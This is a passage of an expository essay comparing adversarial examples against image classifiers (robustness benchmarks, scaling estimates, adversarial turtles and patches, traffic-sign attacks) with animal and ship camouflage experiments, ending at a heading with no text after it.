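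The averages include networks from as early as 2018, and the most robust networks lose less accuracy. The top ten on the main test classify an average of 93.65% of unaltered photographs correctly. The best ordinary network gets 99.5% right, so the top ten still make about 13 times as many errors. This loss may be avoidable, because Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on the dataset's photographs. However, no known training method achieves this on new photographs.

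### A higher score from oscillating neurons

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* a robust accuracy of 76.63% for a network trained without attacked photographs. Its units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit is a direction on a circle, and over several steps it turns towards a direction that depends on its neighbours and the image. If an attack disturbs a few units, the others may turn them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of a photograph from another, and then learns the labels. Training took less than 1/300 of the computation Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network.

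This score isn't comparable with 75.28%. The oscillators start in a random state, so the network can give different answers to the same image. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack for random classifiers, which averages the slope over 20 runs but contains two attacks instead of four. The network's clean accuracy was also lower, at 86.81%.

The team's own tests also suggest that the true figure is lower. The oscillator network's accuracy fell to 70.59% on adversarial examples made against an ordinary network. An attacker who has the network's parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the main attack must have missed many adversarial examples. The slopes probably weren't useless, though, because a search that doesn't use them did worse than the slope-based attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%. Even so, the robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, below the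 leaderboard's best.

Habibi and colleagues say that stronger adapted attacks may lower the figure further. Averaging over runs already adapts the attack to the network's randomness, but nobody outside the team appears to have published an attack designed for this network. Its robustness is also sensitive to the number of coordinates per oscillator. When the researchers used four instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

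### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training simply needs larger networks and more data. They trained networks of one standard design with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic photographs, using seven sets of synthetic photographs of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on the test photographs:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

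N is the number of parameters and D the number of training photographs. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E is the loss that would remain with a network of unlimited size and unlimited data. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic photographs resemble real ones. The formula also predicted the loss well for two sets of photographs that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

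According to the formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, for example, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many photographs. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for their data. With the same computation as an earlier record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%, using a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. With more computation, they reached 73.71%. Amini and colleagues later improved this last network to 75.28%.

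But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic photographs and unlimited computation. The researchers estimated that people would score about the same, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match them. That would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years, and is 700 million times the computation used for the researchers' own record.

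A prediction so far beyond the data could easily be wrong by a large factor, but even if the estimate were a million times too high, a network would still need 700 times the computation of the 2024 record. The plateau is less certain because it depends on the form of the formula. It also describes only one network design and one way of training. Different methods could have a different limit, as Bartoldson and colleagues recognise when they call for better algorithms and architectures.

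### Photographs that no longer fit their labels

To find out why scores might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network had misclassified. Three team members and GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI, labelled all of them. The three people also rated their confidence and afterwards labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, people labelled about 64% of the attacked photographs correctly. Assuming they would also have labelled correctly all 7,371 photographs that the network classified correctly under attack, their score on the full test would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's score would be 85.31%.

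The researchers accepted an attacked photograph as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 photographs no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of the 727, most labellers saw the same wrong object as the network. In the others, they saw no clear object.

The test uses the corrupted-instance definition, so if an attack turns a horse into something that people see as a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" loses a point. Because of photographs like these, a classifier that saw exactly as people do would score below 100%.

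A classifier could score 100% on this test, so Bartoldson and colleagues go too far in concluding that perfect robustness is impossible. It would have to keep the label "horse" even after a photograph has been altered so that people see a deer. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test photographs came very close to 100%. But this rigidity is undesirable, and Tramèr and colleagues criticised it in digit classifiers.

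Removing the 727 invalid photographs from the test raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves the network 17 points behind. Those photographs account for 28% of the network's failures. The other 1,902 failures are mistakes by the researchers' standard.

The human estimate is rough. It comes from three people who knew the study's purpose and labelled only the photographs that had fooled the network. The attack was aimed at the network, so the estimate doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of these tiny photographs even without an attack. Such ordinary mistakes could explain about a third of their errors on the attacked versions, so the close match between the human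 score and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence.

In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in adversarial training can also produce images that no longer fit their labels, so a network may learn from some mislabeled examples.

### How much of image space a class fills

A test score shows how often attacks succeed, but not which other images a network would also label a cat. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random static and changed it step by step to raise the network's confidence in that class, stopping as soon as it passed 90%.

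They then measured how many dimensions the samples span. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions:

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower limit when there are many dimensions.

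| | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network, one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, one class | about 250 | at least 150 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and an ordinary network's classes extend in almost all of them. Salvatore and colleagues compare 3,060 with 20 in their opening illustration, but those figures come from different measures. They argue that a class extending in so many dimensions passes close to every photograph, so a small change is enough to reach it. If they are right, networks can't become robust until their classes have as few dimensions as human ones.

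Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had classes with fewer dimensions. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and all the samples looked like noise. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse had ratios of 80 to 140, and people could recognise the animals.

CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, showed a similar pattern with larger images. Its samples for "a photo of a bedroom" spanned more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did its samples for a string of random letters. Here the researchers required a match about twice as strong as real photographs usually reach, so the sampled set probably contains few real photographs, if any.

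The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because whether an attacker can reach a class also depends on the class's size and position. Salvatore and colleagues calculated distances for a simplified class shaped like an ellipsoid. As the number of dimensions increased to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the class fell from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, and an attacker can move an image by at most 1.74 under the standard limit.

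Real photographs are also a poor stand-in for everything people would accept. People recognise a cat in a noisy photograph or a rough sketch, and a parachute in the drawings over static that Dai and Gifford describe. Including such images can change the comparison a lot. Suppose the photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. Mixing each photograph with an equal amount of static raises the ratio to about 54, and mixing three parts static with one part photograph raises it to about 1,100. People might not recognise much in the second mixture at 32 by 32 pixels. Nobody has measured the ratio for the full set of images people would accept, but it is surely well above 10.

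The way Salvatore and colleagues drew their samples may also explain the trend across the 18 networks. Pure static has a ratio of 3,072, so a ratio of 3,060 means the samples were still almost entirely static when the network became confident. This is a serious flaw in the network, since people would see only noise. A network that resists small changes to photographs probably resists small changes to static as well, so its samples have to move further from static before it becomes confident, which lowers the ratio. Having fewer dimensions could therefore be a result of robustness instead of its cause.

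Robustness also doesn't strictly require every class to have few dimensions. For a photograph to withstand the standard attack, every image within 8/255 of it must have the same label, and those images form a small box that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. If people are robust to changes of this size, their classes contain such boxes too. A classifier could protect every photograph this way and still label all static "frog". Its frog class would have a participation ratio close to 3,072, but an attacker limited to changes of 8/255 could not fool it on any photograph.

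## Camouflage tested on birds, sailors and machines

Camouflage changes the object itself, whereas an attack on a CIFAR-10 network changes the numbers in an image file. An observer must then find or identify the camouflaged object. No perturbation budget limits the change, so a moth's wings can carry any pattern its genes can produce, and a navy can paint a ship however it likes. Because the observer may be an animal, a person or a machine, camouflage is relevant to the broadest meaning of "unavoidable", the claim that an attacker can fool every observer.

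### How camouflage works on an observer

Seeing involves discarding most of the available information. According to *How camouflage works* (Merilaita, Scott-Samuel and Cuthill, 2017), the human retina handles about a billion bits per second, the optic nerve carries about 1% of that, and attention examines only about 100 bits per second in detail. Camouflage exploits the shortcuts that let vision work with so little. For example, a moth resting on bark can match it without reflecting the same mixture of wavelengths, because it only has to stimulate the viewer's few types of colour receptor in the same way, at the level of detail the viewer can make out (Cuthill, 2019, *Camouflage*).

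Biologists distinguish several mechanisms of camouflage. Some keep the observer from noticing the animal, while others let the observer see it but mistake it for something else.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Background matching | The animal has the colours and textures of its surroundings | Prevents detection |
| Disruptive markings | Strong contrasts near the edge of the body break up its outline | Prevents detection, or recognition of the shape |
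| Countershading | A darker back cancels the shading that light from above produces | Prevents detection |
| Masquerade | The animal resembles something of no interest, such as a twig or a leaf | Causes misidentification |
| Mimicry | The animal resembles another species, often one that predators avoid | Causes misidentification |

In background matching, the best coloring depends on the animal's size relative to the background's pattern. On a checkerboard, an animal much smaller than one square should be plain black or plain white, while one much larger than a square should have a checkerboard pattern. Even a good match can leave a visible outline where the animal's pattern doesn't line up with the background's.

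Disruptive markings break up the body's outline. Some patches at the edge of the body blend into the background and others contrast sharply with the blended patches, so the strongest edges are between patches rather than along the outline. It is hard to say whether this prevents detection or recognition. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* lists disruptive markings under avoiding detection, but the definition it quotes covers both.

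Light from above makes the top of a round body brighter than its underside. This cue to solid shape can give an animal away even when its colour matches the background perfectly. Countershading, a back darker than the underside, counteracts the cue. Birds attack artificial caterpillars less often when the backs are darker. But countershading works only if the shading suits the light and the animal stays the right way up.

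Masquerade can in principle work in plain sight, because the predator sees the animal and dismisses it. In practice it is hard to separate from background matching. A stick insect among sticks both looks like a stick and blends in with the others. Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, describe the same problem with cuttlefish that take on the colour and texture of nearby rocks. A predator that swims past may have mistaken the cuttlefish for a rock or not noticed it at all.

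A CIFAR-10 network has to give every picture one of ten labels, so the only mistake it can make is to choose the wrong label. A bird searching a tree trunk can misidentify a moth or fail to notice it, and most camouflage experiments measure failures to notice.

### Blue jays and evolving moths

Bond and Kamil (2002) give the clearest demonstration that a blind search can find an observer's weaknesses, in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*. They had four captive blue jays hunt for digital moths on computer screens. Wild blue jays eat moths that rest on tree trunks by day and are good at finding them. The digital moths were grey triangles about 6 mm high on a grainy grey background. Each moth's chromosome was a string of 936 bits that specified 18 overlapping wing patches and the overall brightness and contrast.

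The experiment repeated a loop once a day:

1. Vary. A computer program made 200 new moths. Each one combined the chromosomes of two parents, and every bit then had a 0.3% chance of flipping, which comes to about three flips per moth.
2. Test on the observer. Each moth appeared once to one of the jays, somewhere on the background. Half of the displays contained no moth. A jay that pecked at a moth got a food pellet, and a jay that found nothing pecked a green circle to move on.
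3. Keep what survives. Moths the jays had overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average moth they had found. Among the moths they had found, slower discovery gave a somewhat better chance.

Bond and Kamil ran this three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time. The program had no model of how a jay sees. It used only the birds' answers and response times, much as a black-box attack uses only a classifier's answers. In one run the jays saw 20,000 moths, far more than the queries a recent black-box attack typically needs. The comparison is loose, since an attack works on one image and the jay experiment changed a whole population.

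The researchers measured camouflage separately from the birds' success by comparing the mix of grey levels on each moth with the mix in the background. This index rose from 0.47 in the starting population to an average of 0.60 over the last five generations. It also rose slightly among moths that bred at random, without birds, because the starting population happened to be easier to see than a typical random one. All three hunted populations ended with a significantly higher index than the moths that bred at random.

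The moths also became more varied, going from 0.27 to 0.53 on the researchers' measure of variety. This was the result they most wanted to test. A predator that has just found several similar items gets better at finding that type and worse at finding others, which biologists call a search image. This gives rare patterns an advantage. The jays' mistakes fit this explanation. They were more likely to miss one of the best-camouflaged moths if it looked different from the last moth they had found. For more conspicuous moths, looking different had no clear effect.

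In a second comparison, a formula replaced the birds. It set each moth's chance of breeding by how well jays had, on average, detected moths with the same index, regardless of how common the pattern was. These moths ended up less varied than the hunted ones but matched the background better. Bond and Kamil expected this, because a jay looking for one type of moth may overlook a fairly conspicuous moth of another type, which then survives.

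These results show that the loop works, but the jays still found most of the moths, including 92% of the most conspicuous, 89% of the middle group and 76% of the best camouflaged. The jays' average accuracy hardly changed over the 100 generations of a run, and it rose from one run to the next. The birds were improving along with the moths, unlike a network under the usual attack, whose weights stay fixed while the attacker searches.

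The experiment's design also limited the moths' camouflage. All the moths had to be symmetrical triangles, and according to Merilaita and colleagues, symmetry makes an animal easier to find. Selection was mild, since moths that the jays found could still breed. An earlier experiment by the researchers who ran this one suggests that camouflage could be much more effective. They added new types of moth with fixed patterns to an existing population, and one type was so hard to see that the jays found very few of them and, at least during the experiment, did not learn to find them reliably. That type took over the population and drove every other type to extinction.

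### Breaking the outline

The jays hunted on a screen, but in *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching*, Cuthill, Stevens and colleagues (2005) put artificial moths on trees outdoors and let wild birds choose which to attack. Each moth had patterned wings and a dead mealworm for a body, which a bird could eat if it spotted the moth. The researchers recorded how long the moths survived.

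The experiment tested whether disruptive markings do anything that background matching doesn't. If a moth is hard to see only because its colours match the bark, their position on the wings shouldn't matter. If markings break up the outline, they should work best where they touch the edge, and strong contrast should help. The survival data supported both predictions about disruptive markings.

The University of Bristol (2005) announced this as the first experimental evidence that camouflage deceives birds in the same way as people. The paper makes a weaker claim and mentions one earlier experiment with non-human predators. It didn't test people, so it couldn't show that they are deceived in the same way. Webster, Hassall and colleagues (2014) later ran a similar test on people, who searched for computer-generated moths. The more patches crossed a moth's edge, the less likely people were to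 find it, even when the extra patches made it match the background less well. So markings of this kind work on both birds and people, although nobody designed the principle for either visual system in particular.

Hugh Cott, the zoologist whose 1940 book shaped the field, thought that the contrast between patches should be as strong as possible, even if some patches no longer matched the background. Merilaita and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Bold patches harm concealment less at the edge of the body than elsewhere, but several experiments found better concealment when the contrasting colours also occurred in the background.

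Predictions taken from human vision can fail with birds, too. *Camouflage Using Surface Disruption* tested markings that interrupt the surface of a moth-like target instead of its outline. Research on human vision suggested that such markings would hide a solid shape better at its corners than along its edges. In nearly 2,000 observations with wild birds, the position of the markings made no detectable difference to survival. Solid targets had about 23% of the risk of attack that flat ones had at any given moment. But the researchers tested solid and flat targets in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

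### Observers that see through it

Camouflage depends on the observer's senses, so a pattern that fools one observer may not fool another. Galloway and colleagues collected examples. Some animals match their background in the colours people can see but stand out in ultraviolet, which many other species see. Silvery fish are hard to spot in open water, but cuttlefish can detect the polarised light these fish reflect and prefer to attack fish that reflect it. Seeing depth with two eyes makes some disruptive patterns less effective, because it reveals the true shape beneath the false edges. Movement also gives most camouflaged animals away.

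In some laboratory tasks, people with colour-deficient vision find camouflaged targets more easily, because irrelevant colours distract everyone else. Those tasks used artificial patterns in which colour was useless by design. When people searched for pictures of camouflaged birds, full colour vision was better overall, though simulated colour-deficient vision was less impaired by changes in brightness.

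None of this means that an observer can always see through camouflage. Transparency comes closest to a disguise that works on everyone, since the viewer sees the real background through the animal. But Cuthill notes that it works much better in water than in air, where the surface of the body reflects and bends light. Muscle also polarises light, which many fish and invertebrates can detect, and even a jellyfish is not invisible. Every kind of animal camouflage in these reviews fails against some observer or under some viewing condition, but every observer tested also misses some camouflaged targets.

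### Dazzle-painted ships

In 1917 Britain began painting ships in bold geometric patterns, and the United States followed. The patterns were meant to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course, speed and size, since no paint makes a ship invisible in all weathers. Crews needed these estimates to aim well ahead of the ship, because a torpedo of the time took almost a minute to cover a kilometre, and a ship moving at 20 knots travels about 570 metres in that time.

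The wartime figures can't show whether the paint worked. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, report that enemy action hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. The rise coincided with a threefold increase in submarine activity, and historians usually credit the fall to convoys. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that only 1% of their dazzle-painted ships had been sunk, but they didn't compare this with the rate for unpainted ships. A century later, Cuthill concluded that there is no good evidence for or against dazzle having reduced losses.

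Laboratory tests have done better because they can isolate one misjudgment at a time. Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) tested speed in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception*. They showed people a patterned rectangle and a plain blurred bar crossing a screen one after the other, and asked which had moved faster. Rectangles with high-contrast zigzags or checks seemed about 7% slower than a plain rectangle when moving at 20 degrees of visual angle per second. At 3.3 degrees per second, or at low contrast, no pattern had any effect. The result for checks is weak because it was only just significant and was one of 16 such comparisons.

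A fast 100-metre ship seen from a kilometre away moves at about 0.7 degrees per second, less than a twentieth of the speed at which the effect appeared. Scott-Samuel and colleagues therefore found no evidence that dazzle disguised the speed of warships. They suggest it might protect a vehicle at close range. If someone fired a rocket-propelled grenade from 70 metres at a Land Rover driving at 90 km/h, a 7% error would make the grenade land about 90 cm behind the point of aim. In *Dynamic Dazzle Distorts Speed Perception*, Hall, Cuthill and colleagues (2016) made the stripes themselves move. Stripes that moved in the target's direction made it seem faster, and stripes that moved in the opposite direction made it seem slower.

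A ship's course is a more promising target for deception. A pattern whose elements shrink towards the bow makes the bow look turned away from the viewer, just as a tiled floor seems to recede because its tiles look smaller in the distance. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, painted model ships this way and had six observers judge their headings through a periscope. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees.

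Most of this error had nothing to do with the paint. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on*, reanalysed his data and separated two effects. One is a bias towards the horizon: people judge a ship to be closer to broadside than it is. The other is the twist that the pattern adds by seeming to turn the bow away. When a ship is heading partly towards the viewer, both effects push the judgment the same way. When it is heading partly away, they oppose each other. Blodgett's observers were wrong by an average of 31.4 degrees in the first situation and 18.0 degrees in the second. If the two effects simply add up, then

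horizon bias = (31.4 + 18.0) / 2 = 24.7 degrees

twist = (31.4 − 18.0) / 2 = 6.7 degrees

Blodgett had found almost no errors for plain grey and black ships, which would have meant that the paint caused all the errors for dazzle ships. Meese and Strong doubted his control, so they ran a new one using his photographs and copies in which they had painted the ships grey. They concluded that the horizon bias occurs with or without dazzle.

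Lovell and colleagues independently found nearly the same figures. Sixteen people, many of them sailors, judged the heading of a computer model of the liner RMS *Mauretania* in six colour schemes. The horizon bias was around 30 degrees and was largest for plain grey. A regular grid of circles, drawn as if receding towards the bow, produced a twist of about 10 degrees. Plain grey for some reason produced a twist of 3.6 degrees, and the dazzle pattern used on the real *Mauretania* added only about 1 degree to that.

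The researchers then simulated torpedo attacks with these errors. The share of hits hardly differed between the colour schemes. The horizon bias already protected grey ships. Dazzle tended to reduce that bias, and on some courses the twist cancelled part of what remained, so a pattern that distorted perception could leave a crew worse off. The results differed for observers with more years of sailing, who had a smaller horizon bias but were just as susceptible to the twist. Against them, a strong twist protected long, fast ships at long distances but could make them easier to hit at short distances.

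Dazzle shows that a painted pattern can shift human judgment in a chosen direction, and that knowing about ships doesn't remove the effect. But a shift of 10 degrees doesn't make a person see a different object, and few wartime patterns produced a shift even that large. The designers worked from drawings, scale models and their own impressions. They had nothing like the jays' daily results to show which patterns had misled a submarine captain.

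### Objects made to fool networks

Dazzle also affects machines. Lovell and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Bekers and two co-authors trained a recognition algorithm on unpainted model ships. In bright weather, painting two test ships in dazzle patterns reduced its accuracy from 72% to 56%. In poor weather, the difference disappeared. The patterns weren't designed to fool this algorithm, and its training included only unpainted ships, so the drop may reflect unfamiliarity more than deception.

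Patterns fitted to a particular network have a much larger effect. Photographs of a real object vary in angle, distance and lighting, and a change computed for one image usually stops working when the view shifts. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by searching for a surface pattern that works on average over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times. A standard photo classifier of the period labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. They also printed a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, which the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and a baseball in 10.

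A person looking at the turtle sees a turtle with a slightly odd shell. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a conspicuous, brightly coloured printed sticker, also optimised over many positions, sizes and angles, that can go next to almost any object. A network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. The error is partly due to the task, which required one label for a picture of two things, though a person would call the second thing a sticker.

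These results ended an early hope that adversarial examples were a laboratory effect that would disappear when the viewpoint changed. But they are poor estimates of how current systems behave, because the networks were classifiers from the mid-2010s and the attackers had full access to them.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not carry over, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier work on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a system therefore has to work on every view during the approach,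 since a single correct reading is enough to register the sign. Making the system detect a sign that isn't there is easier, because one wrong reading can be enough.

A system that takes many looks is harder to fool into missing a sign, but possibly easier to fool into seeing one that isn't there. The rest of the system can make up for some of a network's blind spots, so the cars' better record against hidden signs doesn't show that their networks have fewer of them.

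### Camouflage evolved against artificial observers

The turtle's pattern had to fool a network but not people. Other researchers have used artificial observers to produce ordinary camouflage, which should hide a target from anyone. Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, first used a human in place of the jays. In *Interactive Evolution of Camouflage* (2011), textured discs lie on a photograph, a player removes the easiest ones to see, and the program breeds new textures from those that remain.

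In *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) he replaced the player with a population of small neural networks. These predators learn to locate the discs during their lifetimes, and the ones that hunt badly die out. The prey evolve at the same time. The simulation can produce both well-hidden prey and predators that are good at finding them, which fits what happened with the jays.

In *CamoGAN*, Talas, Fennell and colleagues (2020) trained two networks against each other and tested the resulting camouflage on people. One network generated patterns for an artificial prey animal, and the other tried to tell whether a picture of a natural background contained the animal. As training went on, the patterns became harder for human observers to find, although no human had taken part in producing them. The final patterns also hid the target better than patterns from two established methods of designing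 camouflage.

This is good evidence that searching for patterns that fool a machine can produce camouflage that also works on people. The simplest explanation is that the patterns came to look like the background. A target that resembles its surroundings gives any observer less information for detecting it, so the network and the human viewers didn't have to share an unusual weakness. By contrast, the turtle's shell still gave people everything they needed to recognise it.

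## Whether camouflage and adversarial examples are the same kind of deception

A moth that looks like bark is hard for a bird to see, whereas an invisible perturbation hides nothing in a photograph from people. Turnbull and Čevora (2023) nevertheless argue, in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, that camouflage and adversarial examples are the same thing. In their view, some inputs will fool any perceptual system that sorts what it sees into fixed categories, whether a bird, a person or a network. If they are right, better engineering could make adversarial examples rarer but never eliminate them.

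Turnbull and Čevora put two pictures side by side. One is a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after someone adds faint noise. The other shows a real rifle disguised as a toy. Most people find it reasonable to mistake the rifle for a toy but absurd to mistake the pig for an airliner. Turnbull and Čevora see a double standard, because people treat their own mistakes as a natural part of vision and a machine's mistakes as failures. They base their argument on the claims that fixed categories must have boundaries, that the symmetries of images multiply the points near those boundaries, and that an image is not the object it shows.

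### Fixed categories have boundaries

Izza and Marques-Silva prove the first claim by following a straight line from one image to another. Turnbull and Čevora use topology instead. A classifier whose answer never jumps would have to split the cube of all images into pieces that don't touch, which is impossible because the cube is connected. They call the resulting jumps formal instability. They also define computational instability, in which the change must exceed some minimum size, and they accept that neither kind matters if a random input almost never falls in the unstable region.

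The claim is also true of a perfect classifier, so it can't explain why networks make mistakes. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) gives another reason to doubt that the task is to blame. One can make a robust classifier vulnerable to invisible changes without altering its performance on natural images, for example by first passing each image through a decoder for hidden messages. The vulnerable version does the same task as the original, so the task can't be what makes it fragile. This argument assumes that a robust classifier exists.

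Turnbull and Čevora try to show that even very simple image filters produce wild instability. They mark four points on one diagonal of a square, such as the midpoint (1/2, 1/2), and colour the rest of the square according to which of the four is nearest, measuring distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. In some regions the colours mix so finely that Turnbull and Čevora conclude every neighbourhood there contains more than one colour.

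A simpler explanation for the mixing is a tie in distance. The coordinates of each of the four points add up to 1, so any point (x, y) above and to the right of all four is exactly x + y − 1 away from each of them. The colours in that region depend only on how the computer broke the tie, probably through rounding errors. A rule that always picks the first of the tied points would give the region a single colour.

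### Symmetries and the unstable share

A picture of a pig still shows a pig after someone shifts, mirrors or rotates it. Turnbull and Čevora estimate that the number of such transformations grows in proportion to k² for an image with k values. If an image lies close to a decision boundary, so do its transformed copies. Turnbull and Čevora therefore conclude that larger images have more unstable points.

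But if a classifier ignores shifts and rotations, and a photograph keeps its label under every change of a certain size, then so does every shifted or rotated copy. Counting copies therefore doesn't show what share of images is vulnerable.

Symmetry could still do harm by bringing the classes closer together, since a picture of a dog may be nearer to a shifted picture of a cat than to the unshifted one. The effect is small for images of static. Two random colour images of 32 by 32 pixels are typically 22.6 apart in L2 distance. If shifts wrap around the edges, one of them has 8,192 shifted, rotated and mirrored copies, and the nearest copy is typically still about 21.8 from the other image.

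Turnbull and Čevora then reach a conclusion that sits oddly with their title. The number of copies grows only as k², but the volume of a ball of radius ε around each copy is

π^(k/2) · ε^k / Γ(k/2 + 1)

where Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to fractions. This volume shrinks far faster than the number of copies grows. They infer that the unstable share of all images tends to zero as the resolution rises, and they recommend higher resolution as a defence.

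For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a radius of 0.1, the 8,192 balls have a total volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³⁴. They surround only one boundary point and its copies, but a boundary has infinitely many points. Turnbull and Čevora recognise this but argue that the ratio is still conclusive, because the whole cube has a volume of only 1.

The classifier that separates light images from dark ones shows that it does not. Shifting, turning or mirroring an image never changes its average brightness, so this classifier has all the symmetries they assume. At every resolution, the L2 distance from a random image to the classifier's boundary is typically about √(1/12), or 0.29, and about 27% of all images lie within 0.1 of the boundary. If the attacker may instead change each pixel value by a fixed amount, the share of images whose label can be changed rises towards 100% as the resolution increases.

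Experiments also count against the recommendation. The networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked became easier to fool at higher resolutions. Even a correct theorem about the volume of the unstable region would have little bearing on photographs, which fill almost none of the cube.

### What an image leaves out

The most useful part of the argument is the claim that an image is not its object. A photograph doesn't record the size of an object or what lies behind it, and infinitely many scenes could have produced the same picture. Someone may be holding a printed photograph in front of the camera. Turnbull and Čevora add that most training sets give each picture a single label. If a picture shows both a cat and a dog, training can penalize a classifier for a correct answer.

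Missing information explains the disguised rifle well, because the paint and plastic hide the evidence that it is a rifle. It doesn't explain the altered photograph of the pig, which still contains enough information for anyone to recognise the animal, so the network must have failed to use information that it had.

Turnbull and Čevora reply that people have unstable regions too, and they point to the well-known collages of chihuahuas and muffins. In those pictures, though, the dogs look like muffins. Turnbull and Čevora concede that people want a network to be unstable in exactly the places where human vision is unstable. Networks are far from this. The ordinary networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied assigned class labels with high confidence to images that look like static to people.

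The other defences Turnbull and Čevora suggest are more plausible than higher resolution, but limited. Context helps when a picture lacks the information needed for the right answer, but the picture of the pig has that information. More complete labels would remove one source of error, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that finer labels can also improve robustness. Limiting how often attackers can query the system makes an attack harder but doesn't stop attacks that transfer from a substitute network.

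### Five points of comparison

Even if the general argument fails, camouflage and invisible perturbations could still work in the same way.

| | Camouflage | Invisible perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | Any size, including the object's whole surface or shape | Within a small budget |
| Source of the correct answer | The scene: the moth is on the branch or it isn't | People, usually through the label of the original photograph |
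| Access to the observer | Only its behaviour, such as which moths it eats | Often all of the network's parameters, sometimes only its answers |
| Method of search | Random variation and selection, or a designer's judgement | Usually following the slope of the loss |
| Adaptation by the observer | Learns during its life and evolves over generations | Usually none once training has ended |

Several of these differences are matters of convention. Researchers chose the small limits on how much an image may change, and the printed turtle and the toaster sticker aren't held to them. A black-box attack has no more access to a network than the digital moths had to the blue jays, and it can use the same kind of blind search. A more important difference is that a jay keeps learning after an attack, while a finished network usually doesn't. Adversarial training lets a network adapt to attacks as a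 predator does, but only until training stops.

An even more important difference is where the correct answer comes from. The correct label for a perturbed photograph is whatever people say it shows when they have time to look, so they can't be wrong about it, whereas any observer can be wrong about a camouflaged moth.

Camouflage and adversarial examples also differ in what they do to the evidence, which the table leaves out. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* describes the Bell-Whaley matrix, which military analysts use to sort deceptions into six types. Three hide the real thing, by making it invisible, disguising it or confusing the observer. The others show something false, by imitating another thing, inventing a false reality or drawing attention elsewhere. Most camouflage fits one of these descriptions, because it removes evidence of the animal or supplies false evidence of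 something else. An invisible perturbation adds something that affects the network, but a person still sees all the evidence of the pig and no false evidence of anything else.

Showing the same image to another capable observer can help tell the two situations apart. If that observer gets the right answer, as happens easily with the pig, the evidence was there and the first observer failed to use it. If every observer fails, as when jays, people and networks all overlook a moth, the evidence may be gone, although the observers could all share a weakness.

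Engineers who want to fool both people and detectors treat the two aims as separate problems. *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) describes a method that first makes an object's texture blend into the scene for human eyes, then alters parts of the texture to fool a detector. There is a trade-off between the two aims.

### Two objects with the same image

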